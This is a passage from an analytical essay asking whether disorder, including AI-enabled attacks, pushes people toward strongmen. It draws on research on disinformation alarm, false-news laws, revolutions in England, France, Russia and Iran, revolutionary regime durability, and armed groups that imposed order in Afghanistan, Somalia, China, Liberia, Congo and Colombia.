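The argument about strongmen can hold even if falsehoods have little effect on what people believe, because it requires only that people lose confidence in their own judgement. They could lose it without ever seeing a malicious fake. A newspaper's quiz made German readers more worried, and politicians and campaigners issue much stronger warnings than a quiz does.

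### Who people want to police falsehood

Alarming warnings about disinformation can increase support for censorship. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) gave some Americans a text that emphasised the dangers of disinformation indiscriminately, and others a balanced account. The alarming text raised both perceived danger and support for heavily restrictive regulation of online speech. The balanced text lowered perceived danger and did not increase support for such regulation. This is the closest test of whether fear of falsehood makes people want an official judge of truth, and it suggests that a leader trying to consolidate power could benefit from exaggerating the problem. The Future of Free Speech's *EU Democracy Shield Response* (2025) warns that such alarm can also make ordinary disagreement look like the product of manipulation.

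People may direct their anger at AI instead of at speech. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes experiments in which Americans who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of stricter oversight and of a complete stop to AI development. A ban on AI would give the state a lot of power, but not the power to decide which criticisms of the state are true.

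Surveys show substantial support for official restrictions on falsehood, but they do not show that support growing as AI has spread. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 51% of Americans wanted the government to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information, down from 55% in 2023, according to MediaPost's *Support For Online Content Restrictions Slips Among Americans, Pew Finds*. Support for restrictions by technology companies fell from 65% to 60%. Politics may explain part of the decline. Calvert (2025) notes in *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities Buttresses an Executive Order* that Pew conducted the survey soon after Donald Trump returned to office and issued an order against federal censorship.

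Survey answers also depend on the question. In December 2025, Pew Research Center asked who should be most responsible for making sure that Americans know how to check the news. *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News* reports that 44% chose individuals themselves, 22% news organisations and only 9% the government. The main finding of the Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* is its title.

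Specialists are divided too. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 of the 454 experts it invited. Government regulation was the most common choice for both the most effective remedy (30%) and the least effective (15%).

### Official and independent judges

Governments that gain the power to punish falsehood have often used it on their critics. Schuenemann (2022) counts false news among the leading justifications for restricting communication, and finds that even democracies widely accept this justification. A few weeks before Malaysia's 2018 election, the government passed a law against fake news, and police used it to investigate the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad. He won anyway, and parliament later repealed the law. In 2022 Russia's government, which had told many contradictory stories about the downing of flight MH17, made it a crime to spread "false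 information" about its armed forces. A court sentenced a Moscow councillor, Alexei Gorinov, to seven years in prison under that law for criticising the war in Ukraine at a council meeting.

Malaysia's false-news law failed to save the government because voters could still vote the government out. In Russia, where voters could not do that, a similar law strengthened a ruler who was already secure. A false-news law is therefore more dangerous where other checks on power are already gone. Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban on deepfakes even in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held that speech does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. They thought officials might use such a ban to prosecute people who parodied them.

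Independent judges of truth can do some of what an official one would do, without giving one institution the final word. Newspapers investigate and compete to correct one another. On the social network X, volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. In Taiwan, people can forward suspicious messages to a chatbot run by the civic project Cofacts, which replies with assessments written by volunteers. Under provenance standards, a photograph or video carries a cryptographically signed record of where it came from and how it has changed. Schroeder and colleagues favour a related approach in which platforms look for fake accounts and hidden coordination, so that nobody has to rule on whether a post is true. They warn that governments could abuse even these rules to punish particular platforms.

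All of these methods have gaps. A missing signature does not prove that a video is fake, and Chesney and Citron expected provenance systems to be of limited use until the dominant platforms adopted them. Volunteers can be biased, and a swarm might pose as volunteers. Checks that require opponents to agree are also slow, so a false story may spread widely before a correction appears. A government's case for becoming the judge of truth is strongest during an attack, when nobody can wait for the volunteers to agree.

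## Revolutions that ended in dictatorship

Surveys and experiments can measure how people react to an attack or a fake video, but not what they do when a government falls. Revolutions provide better evidence of that. People in England in the 1640s, France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979 rose against their monarch, went through years of disorder, and came under a ruler or party that voters could not remove.

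Revolutions that end in dictatorship usually follow a similar sequence. The old state loses control of its soldiers and police, and several armed groups compete to replace it. War, or an attempt to restore the old rulers, then threatens the new government. The best-organised force wins, and the institutions it built for the emergency remain after the emergency ends. A popular, simpler explanation is that people grew so tired of disorder that they welcomed whoever could end it. A public wish for order might decide the outcome at any point in the sequence, but organisation and force might also be enough without it.

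The American historian Crane Brinton thought public weariness played an important part in the rise of strongmen after revolutions. In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938) he likened the English, American, French and Russian revolutions to a fever. Moderates take over first but lose control to extremists, who are fewer but better organised and who rule by terror. When people can bear no more, the terror ends, and a strongman often presides over the recovery. In this account, though, weariness takes effect only after the better-organised group has won power. The American Revolution also fits the pattern poorly, since it had neither a reign of terror nor a dictator.

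*The Evolving Study of Revolution* (Beissinger, 2023) places Brinton in an early school that expected all revolutions to pass through the same stages. A later school focused on the condition of the state. Its best-known member, the sociologist Theda Skocpol, compared France, Russia and China in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) and gave little weight to what people wanted. In her account, a state breaks down when wars and foreign rivalries require more resources than it can raise, and peasants revolt once it can no longer stop them. The winners have to build an army and an administration under threat, so the new state ends up stronger and more centralised than the one that fell.

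### England and France: power from an army

Oliver Cromwell owed his power to an army that Parliament had created in 1645 to defeat Charles I. In December 1648 its officers expelled the members of Parliament who wanted to negotiate with the king, and in 1653 Cromwell used musketeers to remove the rest. He ruled as Lord Protector until he died in 1658. His son Richard succeeded him but could not control the army and lost power within nine months. The generals then quarrelled, and by 1660 many people badly wanted order, but they looked to a restored king and Parliament to provide it rather than to another general.

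In France, Louis XVI was nearly bankrupt in 1789 and could not trust his troops in Paris, some of whom joined the attack on the Bastille. A war that began in 1792 helped bring down the monarchy. In 1793 the elected Convention gave emergency powers to a Committee of Public Safety, and revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. But this emergency dictatorship ended after the Convention turned against the committee's best-known member, Maximilien Robespierre, in July 1794 and later took back most of the committee's powers.

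From 1795 France was a republic under the Directory, five executives who shared power with two elected chambers. Brown's *A nation compromises its democratic ideals in an effort to safeguard them* describes a country with extremist violence, corruption and bitter partisanship, where fewer people voted at each election. When royalists did well in 1797, the directors used troops to annul the results in about half the country. The next year they removed many left-wing winners. These coups kept the directors in office but made them dependent on generals.

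Napoleon Bonaparte's coup of November 1799 began inside the government and was justified by a partly staged emergency. One of the directors, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, wanted a stronger executive and needed a popular general to help him impose it. The conspirators announced a radical plot as a pretext to move the legislature out of Paris. When deputies shouted Bonaparte down, his brother Lucien, who presided over the lower chamber, told the guards that men with daggers were terrorising the deputies, and soldiers cleared the hall. Revolt and banditry continued in the provinces, but the foreign danger had eased because French armies had won important victories in Switzerland and Holland that autumn.

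Bonaparte asked for the public's approval only after he had seized power. His new constitution was already in force when the government announced that about three million people had voted for it and 1,562 against. The historian Claude Langlois later found that the interior ministry, by then under Lucien, had roughly doubled the yes votes. Voters also had to sign public registers, so opposing the constitution carried a risk. Plebiscites in 1802 and 1804, which made Bonaparte consul for life and then emperor, each recorded more than 3.5 million yes votes. Some of this support was probably real, because by 1802 he had made peace abroad, reached an agreement with the Pope and suppressed much of the banditry. The wish for order seems to have helped him more in extending his power than in seizing it.

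Historians disagree about how much freedom France still had when Napoleon took power. Brown thinks the country was already becoming a "liberal security state" that relied on soldiers for policing. In *Isser Woloch's Response Essay*, Woloch agrees that the Directory helped make dictatorship possible, but argues that the future of France's partly democratic politics remained undecided until the coup. If Woloch is right, ten years of disorder had made a strongman possible but not inevitable.

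### Russia: a party that did not promise order

In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on protesters and joined them, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated. A Provisional Government took over the ministries, but many soldiers obeyed the Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by workers and soldiers.

The army's commander-in-chief, Lavr Kornilov, promised order more plainly than anyone else that year. In late summer he sent troops towards Petrograd, but the attempt collapsed after railway workers held up the trains and agitators talked his soldiers out of fighting. Weapons handed out to defend the city reached the Red Guards, a workers' militia close to the Bolshevik party. Kornilov's attempt to take power therefore strengthened the Bolsheviks, who promised peace, land and bread.

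The Bolsheviks took the capital in October. They were better placed there than their rivals, with a committed membership, the Red Guards and the sympathy of much of the garrison. But Levitsky and Way (2022) point out in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that the party had almost no forces outside the major cities and suffered from loose discipline. In a national election a few weeks later, the Bolsheviks won about 24% of the vote and the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with strong peasant support, won about 40%. The Bolsheviks let the new assembly meet for one day in January 1918 and then closed it.

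Civil war completed the move to dictatorship. The Bolsheviks fought the White armies, which had British, French, Japanese and American support, and built a Red Army of about five million, with political commissars to watch its officers. The war also gave the Bolsheviks the means to destroy the other socialist parties. Some people backed them out of fear that a White victory would bring back the landlords, rather than from a desire for dictatorship.

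The main White armies had lost by March 1921, when sailors at the Kronstadt naval base demanded freely elected soviets. The government crushed their revolt. That same month the Communist Party, as the Bolsheviks now called themselves, banned organised factions among its members. The ban lasted nearly as long as the regime. The political police, founded in December 1917 as an "extraordinary commission", also survived under a series of new names.

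The party also replaced the seizure of peasants' grain with a regular tax, much as a bandit does in Olson's theory once he settles down. This gave peasants some predictability, but only after the party had defeated its armed rivals.

### Iran: mosques, committees and a second army

Iran's shah had crushed most parties and unions but not the mosques. During the 1970s, clerics used the mosques to spread recorded sermons by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who was in exile. When the army declared itself neutral in February 1979, this network gave Khomeini's followers an advantage over the liberals and leftists who had also fought the shah. Neighbourhood committees, many of them based in mosques, began policing the streets. In the spring Khomeini created the Revolutionary Guard, partly as a counterweight to the regular army. The prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, led the official government but could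 not control the committees or the revolutionary courts. He resigned in November, after students seized the American embassy.

Khomeini had far more public support than the Bolsheviks. According to the official count, 98% of voters approved an Islamic republic in March 1979, although the ballot offered only yes or no and there was not yet a constitution. Many who voted yes may have wanted an end to the monarchy more than rule by clerics. Levitsky and Way write that many of Khomeini's own allies fiercely resisted his plan for an Islamic republic.

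Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. In June 1981 Iran's parliament removed the elected president, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr. The same month, the People's Mojahedin, an armed group combining Islam with left-wing ideas, rose against the clerics. Bombings that summer killed the head of the ruling party, the new president and the prime minister. The authorities executed thousands of people over the next few years. In 1983 they banned Tudeh, the communist party, even though it had supported them.

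These bombings resemble the attacks in the AI argument more closely than anything in the French or Russian cases. They were real, frequent and frightening, and they helped the rulers justify destroying their rivals. But the clerics already had armed men and their own courts, and a government without them might have fallen.

| | What the winner had beforehand | Public support on record | End of the new rule |
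|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1653 | A victorious army | No national vote | Collapsed within a year of Cromwell's death |
| France, 1799 | Loyal troops, military fame and allies in office | A falsified plebiscite after the coup | Foreign armies defeated Bonaparte in 1814 |
| Russia, 1917 | A party, a militia and support in the garrison | About 24% in a national election | 1991 |
| Iran, 1979 | A clerical network and a revered leader | 98% in a yes-or-no referendum | Still in power in 2022 |

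In all four countries, the new rulers controlled armed men before any vote. Public approval helped them in France and Iran, but the lack of it did not stop the Bolsheviks.

### Why some revolutionary regimes last

Cromwell's regime depended on one man, while the Soviet regime outlived Lenin by 67 years. Levitsky and Way trace such endurance to social revolution. They define this as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, with mass mobilisation and the collapse of the state, followed by a rapid transformation of the state and society. New rulers who seize property or attack religion make powerful enemies at home and abroad. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions Levitsky and Way list led to civil or foreign war.

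A regime that survives this reaction emerges stronger in three ways. Its leaders stick together because they fear a common enemy. Its army grows out of the revolutionary movement, so party leaders and commanders are often the same people. And the war gives it a reason and the means to destroy landowners, churches, rival parties and anyone else who could organise opposition. Autocracies fall mainly through splits among leaders, military coups and mass protest, and the regime now has some protection from each. Stalin purged 90% of his top officers in 1937–38 without facing a coup.

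Levitsky and Way started from a list of 355 autocracies since 1900 and kept those that came to power irregularly, from outside the state, and tried to transform society. They also added two governments that had fallen too quickly to be on the list. The resulting 20 regimes followed three paths:

| Path | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Military defeat soon after taking power | Finland (1918), Hungary (1919), Cambodia (1975–79), Afghanistan (1996–2001) |
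| Compromise with opponents, then instability | Algeria (1962–), Bolivia (1952–64), Guinea-Bissau (1974–99) |
| Survival of a war or serious military threat | Albania (1944–91), Angola (1975–), China (1949–), Cuba (1959–), Eritrea (1993–), Iran (1979–), Mexico (1915–2000), Mozambique (1975–), Nicaragua (1979–90), Russia (1917–91), Rwanda (1994–), Vietnam (1954–), Yugoslavia (1945–90) |

Dates with no end year mean the regime was still in power in 2022. According to Levitsky and Way, 71% of revolutionary autocracies lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were constant, it would be about 1.1% a year for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the others. According to the magazine Inkstick, revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15.

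These figures come from *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020), a statistical study of all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Its main analysis leaves out Finland and Hungary, whose revolutionary governments fell within months. Including them would lower the 71% to about 64%. A few very long-lived regimes also strongly influence the results. When Lachapelle and colleagues dropped Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam and adjusted for regime type, such as party or military rule, revolutionary regimes still had an estimated 46% lower risk of collapse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test may be too strict, because strong ruling parties are partly a product of revolution, and adjusting for them hides some of its effect.

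The theory reverses part of the argument about strongmen, because it holds that the disorder that makes revolutionary regimes durable comes mostly from the reaction to their own radical policies. A new ruler who simply calmed the country down would not gain durability this way. Bolivia's revolutionaries, for example, compromised with their opponents, and the army overthrew them after 12 years.

Even the strongest of these regimes weaken with age. Levitsky and Way find that leaders become less united once the founders die, and that younger officers are less willing to fire on crowds. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, which was terrible for the people living under it but well short of permanent lock-in.

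### How often revolutions end this way

Famous revolutions are a misleading sample, because many became famous for transforming a country by force. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested three well-known arguments, including Skocpol's, that rested on cases chosen for their outcomes. Using cases chosen without regard to outcome, she reached a different conclusion from the original each time.

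Beissinger (2022), in *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, compares revolutions to hurricanes. By his figures, one in eight tropical disturbances becomes a depression, one in ten depressions becomes a tropical storm, and 60% of tropical storms become hurricanes. Fewer than one disturbance in a hundred therefore becomes a hurricane, which someone who studied only hurricanes would not discover.

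His own dataset contains 345 revolutionary episodes, including failures. Fewer than a quarter were social revolutions, which try to transform a country's class structure and have largely died out since the mid-1990s. The most common kind today is the "urban civic" revolution, in which huge crowds fill a city centre to remove a corrupt and repressive government. Social revolutions were very good at creating order but brought enormous losses of freedom. Urban civic revolutions have increased freedom and accountability, though to levels below those of the average electoral democracy, and the gains tend to shrink. Tarrow, in *What's New in Revolutions?*, doubts that the two kinds are so distinct, noting for example that Tunisia's revolution began with economic demands in the provinces.

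*Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (Clarke 2022) uses the 123 revolutions in Beissinger's data that succeeded in taking power after 1900. At most 20 of them, or about 16%, produced one of Levitsky and Way's regimes, so the Russian path has been unusual. The overall risk of dictatorship is not 16%, because other revolutions produced dictatorships of other kinds.

Democracy is much more likely to follow a nonviolent campaign than a violent one. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Bartkowski (2017) reports their finding that, five years after a successful campaign, the chance that the country was a democracy was 57% if the campaign had been nonviolent and 6% if it had been violent. After failed campaigns, the chances were 35%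 and 4%. Democracy was about as rare after violent campaigns that succeeded as after those that failed, which suggests that many took place in countries where democracy was unlikely anyway.

These figures also depend on how researchers classify cases. Bartkowski calls the Iranian revolution nonviolent, while Levitsky and Way count it among violent social revolutions. Reclassifying one large case like this changes how dangerous peaceful revolution looks.

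Peaceful revolutions are easier to reverse because the old rulers often keep their army. Clarke found that counter-revolutions, meaning attempts to restore the old regime by irregular means such as coups, reversed 22 of the 123 revolutions, and most of those 22 had been largely nonviolent. About half of such attempts succeeded after nonviolent revolutions, compared with about 10% after very violent ones. In Cuba, a peaceful uprising in 1933 produced a divided government that fell to a coup after 100 days. The revolutionaries who took power in 1959 had their own army and defeated at least three attempts to remove them.

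Public weariness may matter most in these reversals. Waging Nonviolence (2018) describes how rival protest movements in Thailand disrupted politics for years after 2006, until the army took over in 2014. It argues that people who are fed up with disruption and uncertainty often help authoritarians return. The army also needed the means to seize power, which it had from the start. But according to openDemocracy, 60 of 78 political transitions that began with nonviolent resistance ended with at least a minimal level of democracy.

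### Portugal and the revolutions of 1989

Portugal went through nearly every stage of the sequence but did not become a dictatorship again. Junior officers overthrew the old dictatorship in April 1974. Over the next 19 months the country had six provisional governments, workers occupied farms, the state took over the banks, and mobs attacked Communist Party offices in the north. Supporters of a conservative general attempted a coup in March 1975, and left-wing paratroopers rebelled in November. António Ramalho Eanes, an army officer, directed the operation that put them down.

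Eanes had soldiers, a frightened public and a reputation for restoring order. He was elected president in 1976 under a new democratic constitution and left office after two terms. Military officers kept a veto over some laws until 1982.

Portugal avoided a new dictatorship partly because it had voted before the crisis ended. In the election of April 1975, with turnout above 90%, the Socialists won about 38% and the Communists about 12%. The result showed how little support the revolutionary left had, and the moderate officers could defend an elected assembly instead of themselves. Russia's voters had rejected the Bolsheviks too, but no force in the capital was willing and able to defend the assembly they elected. Portugal also avoided a civil war, which would have given the winning side a reason to destroy its rivals.

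In 1989 communist governments fell in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. Only Romania's revolution involved large-scale killing. Levitsky and Way exclude the other five from their list because they were peaceful, and note that most transitions left armies and other important parts of the state intact. Nobody had to build a new army, and the Soviet Union did not invade to restore the old order.

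Prices in Poland rose by nearly 600% in 1990 and many workers lost their jobs, but voters kept replacing their governments through elections. Economic hardship alone did not produce a strongman where the state kept working. The collapse of communism had worse results elsewhere, including war in Yugoslavia and continued rule by former communist bosses in much of Central Asia.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

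Disorder caused by AI, like a revolution, could favour whoever is already organised, regardless of what the public wants. Beissinger observes that the internet weakens the ties between crowds and political parties, which makes it harder for leaders to restrain their followers. Such a crowd might bring down a government with no one ready to replace it, leaving an opening for a smaller but better-prepared group.

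But revolutions have leaders who want to govern, and their opponents can defeat them or negotiate with them. People who use AI to rob banks or sabotage power grids may never meet or share an aim, so their attacks create no rival government. Levitsky and Way also argue that revolutions occur only where war, decolonisation or the breakdown of a highly personal dictatorship has already disabled the state. The break-ins and outages of 2026 left the army and police intact in every country affected.

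If the army stays intact, the danger is more likely to come from people already in or near power, as it did in France in 1799. Similarly, Levitsky and Way leave Hitler and Mussolini off their list because both came to power through existing institutions, with help from state officials, and the state never collapsed.

Fighting anonymous attackers would probably bind soldiers to a new ruler less than fighting a White army would. But anonymous attackers cannot surrender, so a state of emergency declared against them would have no obvious end. If AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler could also do without much of the organisation that revolutionaries took years to build, such as the Soviet security police's roughly 11 million informers.

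## State collapse and the movements that imposed order

When a state collapses, several armed groups each hold part of the country, and people have to deal with all of them. No one takes over the ministries, barracks and capital city the way revolutionaries usually do. Collapsed states are the closest modern examples of Hobbes's state of nature. In some, people tired of disorder helped a harsh new ruler to power. Others became democracies or stayed divided for decades.

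### Checkpoints and the demand for one ruler

A truck driver crossing a collapsed state pays at every checkpoint, and each armed group sets its toll without caring how much trade it costs the others. Suppose that the number of trucks using a road each day is 100 minus the total toll in dollars, and that each group charges whatever earns it the most:

| Groups with a checkpoint | Total toll per truck | Trucks per day | Total collected per day |
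|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 4 | $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| 9 | $90 | 10 | $900 |

In the second row, if one group drove out the other three, merchants would pay less and the winner would collect more than all four had collected together. A movement that promises to clear the road can therefore ask merchants for money before it holds any territory.

Those numbers are invented, but merchants in Somalia described the same problem to the political scientist Aisha Ahmad. In *The Security Bazaar* (Ahmad, 2015), a trader who moved sugar inland from the capital, Mogadishu, says that insecurity added at least $3.50 to the price of each sack. A fifteen-minute drive could take five or six hours. The head of Coca-Cola in Mogadishu could produce 285,000 cases a month but sold about 15,000, because getting the rest past the checkpoints would have made it too expensive to sell.

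Merchants also need someone to settle disputes, since a trader who cannot enforce a contract can safely deal only with relatives and friends. To meet these needs, a group must have fighters who obey orders instead of robbing trucks themselves, money to pay the fighters, and judges whose decisions people accept. Many groups that succeeded also had a foreign backer.

### The Taliban, 1994–1996

Afghanistan's Soviet-backed government fell in April 1992, and factions of the mujahideen guerrillas who had fought it divided the country. Around the southern city of Kandahar, gunmen at checkpoints regularly robbed and raped travellers. *Background information on the Taliban movement*, a digest of press reports from 1994 and 1995, describes how a religious scholar, Mohammad Omar, gathered 30 to 50 students who were angry about this. In July 1994 a local commander allegedly raped and killed three women.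 Omar's group executed him, and people began asking it to deal with other injustices.

In September about 100 Taliban attacked a checkpoint whose commander had been charging exorbitant tolls, and in October they took 25 to 30 more checkpoints. Merchants in Kandahar and in Quetta, across the border in Pakistan, supported them. In early November the Taliban freed a hijacked Pakistani convoy and captured Kandahar in four days of fighting that killed about 50 people. They then sent religious envoys ahead of their troops to ask other commanders to disarm, and reportedly paid some of them. Most commanders in the south gave way. By February 1995 the Taliban had about 25,000 fighters and more than 200 captured tanks.

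The Taliban reopened the roads and largely ended banditry where they ruled. They also set up religious courts, barred women from working outside the home and closed schools to girls. One official rejected elections, arguing that most Afghans were illiterate and could not choose honest leaders.

The Taliban damaged their reputation as liberators at Kabul, the capital, when they fired rockets into the city and killed civilians after government troops drove them back in March 1995. A resident told *The Washington Post* that people now considered them "just another group of warriors". The Taliban did not enter Kabul until 26 September 1996, according to Rubin's *Testimony on the Situation in Afghanistan*.

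Foreign help probably accounted for much of the change in those 18 months. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan's Support of the Taliban* notes that government forces routed the Taliban near the western city of Herat in April 1995. By August, Taliban units in pickup trucks were outflanking the same army with mobile tactics new to the war. Pakistan denied giving military support, but American documents published by the National Security Archive (2007) describe Pakistani funding, arms and advice. Trade also continued to fund the movement. Human Rights Watch cites a World Bank estimate that the Taliban earned $75 million in 1997 by taxing smuggling between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

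The wish for order therefore helped the Taliban most in the south, where they shared an ethnicity with most people. Elsewhere they relied much more on force.

### Somalia's Islamic Courts

Somalia's government fell in 1991, and warlords divided the country along clan lines. Clans in Mogadishu set up courts that applied Islamic and customary law, and from 1994 businesspeople helped fund them. In 1999 leading merchants stopped paying the warlords of their own clans, hired the warlords' gunmen and put them under the courts' command. But each court had authority only over its own clan, so a thief could rob people in a neighbouring district and escape punishment by returning home.

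Between 2004 and 2006 a judge named Sheikh Sharif helped merge twelve courts into the Islamic Courts Union. One trader told Ahmad that merchants gave each district's court $1,000 a month in early 2004 and $10,000 by the second half of 2005. Ahmad estimates that 70% to 75% of Mogadishu's businesspeople contributed. The warlords could no longer pay their men, many of whom joined the Courts. The Courts took the capital in June 2006 and soon held most of south-central Somalia, according to MERIP's *There and Back Again in Somalia* (2007).

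The chairman of a Mogadishu market said that merchants could pay the Courts $35 for every $100 the warlords had forced them to pay. Ahmad surveyed 1,003 Mogadishu businesspeople who were staying in Kenya in 2009 to test whether cost mattered more than religion or clan. She asked which government they had done best under. For each point higher that people rated their remembered costs under the warlords on a five-point scale, their odds of choosing the Courts over an earlier transitional government were about a third higher. People who trusted devout Muslims more in business were less likely to choose the Courts. People who had prospered under the Courts might remember them as cheaper, so the survey may exaggerate the role of cost.

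Only 20% said they had done best under the Courts, while 54% chose the transitional government of 2000–2004, which shared power among the clans but never controlled the warlords. Another 16.5% chose having no government at all. Evidently, many merchants backed the Courts as a cheaper alternative to the warlords but did not consider them the best government Somalia could have.

The merchants who had funded the Courts lost their influence once the Courts had won. While several armed groups competed, merchants could take their money elsewhere, but the victory ended that competition. The Courts replaced voluntary contributions with compulsory taxes and restricted cigarettes and qaat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant. A cigarette trader who had been one of their main funders could neither change the policy nor safely stop paying.

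Nobody knows how long the Courts would have lasted, because Ethiopia invaded with American support at the end of 2006 and quickly overthrew them. Hardliners in the Courts had threatened holy war against Ethiopia. Al-Shabaab, the Courts' militia, survived as a more extreme movement and controlled much of the countryside by 2010.

### The Nationalists in China

China broke up among warlords after its president, the general Yuan Shikai, died in 1916. The Nationalist Party held only a southern base until the Soviet Union sent it money, weapons and advisers from 1923. The advisers helped make the party more disciplined and set up a military academy whose officers were loyal to it. In 1926 the academy's commander, Chiang Kai-shek, marched north. Shanghai bankers lent him millions in 1927, partly because they feared his Communist allies. He massacred the Communists that April. When he wanted more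 money, he had some reluctant businessmen arrested or threatened, so Shanghai's business leaders lost control of their protector even sooner than the Somali merchants did.

The Nationalists took Beijing in June 1928 and announced a period of one-party "tutelage" to prepare the people for constitutional government. They planned for it to last about six years, but a new constitution took effect only at the end of 1947.

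The Nationalists ruled as a dictatorship but did not fully unite China. Chiang had won over many warlords by letting them keep their armies, and in 1930 several of them fought him in a war involving more than a million soldiers. One was Feng Yu-hsiang, whose example later gave Olson the idea of the stationary bandit.

### Liberia's vote for a warlord

Charles Taylor started Liberia's civil war in December 1989. In July 1997, after a peace agreement and under the protection of West African peacekeepers, he won the presidency with about 75% of the vote. His closest rival, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, won about 10%. Some of his supporters chanted that he had killed their mothers and fathers but they would vote for him anyway.

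One explanation for Taylor's victory is that voters expected him to return to war if he lost. Suppose a voter values life under Taylor at 40, peace under Sirleaf at 80 and renewed war at 0. The voter does better with Taylor if the chance that he would fight after losing is above 50%. Liberians had reason to think the chance was high, because his forces had helped turn Monrovia, the capital, into a battlefield in April 1996. But Taylor also had far more money than his rivals and a radio station that reached most of the country, so it is impossible to tell from the result how many people voted out of fear.

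Electing Taylor did not bring lasting peace. Rebels began a new war in 1999, and he resigned and left the country in 2003. Sirleaf won the next election, in 2005, while a large United Nations force kept order. Fear of Taylor as a warlord had helped make him president, but voters could choose someone else once peacekeepers made his return unlikely.

### What makes armed groups settle

Well-known cases cannot show how often armed groups bring order, or why. The best causal evidence comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government lost control of large areas in the 1990s. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, final version 2020) reconstructs the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites between 1995 and 2013. The mines were on average ten hours' walk from the villages. Because there were no official records, surveyors spent a week in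 each village interviewing households and checking their memories against local elders' accounts.

He then used two rises in mineral prices that Congolese armed groups had not caused. In 2000, demand ahead of the launch of Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram, and the price then collapsed. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors worldwide bought it. Comparing places with and without each mineral separates the effect of prices from the effect of region-wide wars.

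Coltan is bulky, so an armed group at a mine can see it leave and tax it. Miners can easily hide gold, so the groups taxed the villages where miners' families spent their money. Converted to the effect of a doubling in the American price, his main estimates are:

| Mineral | What became more likely | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Coltan | An attack on the mines or village | 14 |
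| Coltan | One armed group controlling the mine | 5 |
| Coltan | A tax on ore leaving the mine | 4 |
| Gold | One armed group controlling the village | 8 |
| Gold | An armed group providing security in the village | 10 |
| Gold | A tax administration in the village | 5 |

Valuable coltan therefore attracted violence as well as rulers. It also led armed groups to neglect their village administrations, apparently because taxing ore at the mine was easier.

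Some of these groups came to look much like governments. In 2017 one called NDC-R controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It held censuses, issued tax tokens, punished theft and kept a monopoly on beer sales. It set its 10% tax on business turnover to compete with the official rate.

Whether villagers benefited depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra combined cattle purchases, weddings and the number of newcomers into an index of welfare. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under local and regional militias than would otherwise be expected, and 0.32 higher under members of the Congolese army who ran their own protection rackets. Groups from outside the area, many of them linked to foreign ethnic groups, brought no significant gain. Because militias might have chosen villages that were doing well, he also estimated the effect using a 2003 peace agreement under which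 many groups withdrew. This raised the estimated benefit of militia rule to 0.71 standard deviations, but of the index's three parts, only the increase in newcomers was statistically significant on its own. People may have moved to these villages because other places were worse.

Armed groups also treat people better when they expect to keep taxing them. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found in *On the Ends of the State* that after a military operation stopped Congolese rebels from taxing some villages, the rebels began to plunder them. Negotiating with rebels avoided the plunder, but it damaged the government's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. A weak state that attacks armed groups can therefore make people less safe for a time, which may increase the appeal of anyone who promises to defeat those groups.

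The political scientist Ana Arjona found a similar pattern when she studied 74 communities in Colombia. She argues in *Rebelocracy* that armed groups usually prefer order because it helps them hold territory and win cooperation. They cause disorder when they care mainly about the present, often because rivals are fighting them for control or their own members are undisciplined.

How far armed groups intervene in people's lives depends on the local institutions they find. For about twelve years the FARC guerrillas controlled two villages less than two kilometres apart. In one, they judged disputes, managed divorces and decided who had to leave. In the other, residents obeyed some of the FARC's rules but still took disputes to respected local leaders. Arjona thinks communities with such leaders can resist together, so an armed group settles for less power. If she is right, good local courts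 protect people even after the national government has lost control.

### When armed rivals choose elections

If no group can win, the rivals may prefer an election to a strongman. *The Paradox of “Warlord” Democracy* (Wantchekon, 2004) describes two factions that have fought to a stalemate and live partly by taking what citizens produce. They can go on fighting, invite a powerful outsider to rule with one of them, or disarm and let citizens choose between them. The factions will not agree to invite the outsider, because the one he did not favour would lose.

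An election is less risky. Suppose each faction gets 20 from continued war, 50 from winning an election and 5 from losing one. A faction then prefers the election if its chance of winning is above one in three. Both factions can accept an election if, for instance, they agree that each has a 40% to 60% chance of winning. Citizens also invest more when they can vote out a government that takes too much, which leaves more for everyone.

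Wantchekon thinks this requires factions that depend on citizens' production, voters divided enough that both sides can hope to win, and an outside body to supervise disarmament. El Salvador met these conditions. Coffee production fell by nearly half during its civil war, and by 1984 both sides realised that outright victory was very unlikely. Under a 1992 settlement mediated by the United Nations, the rebels disbanded their forces and competed in elections. In Angola and Sierra Leone, by contrast, armed groups could fund themselves with diamonds whether or not citizens prospered.

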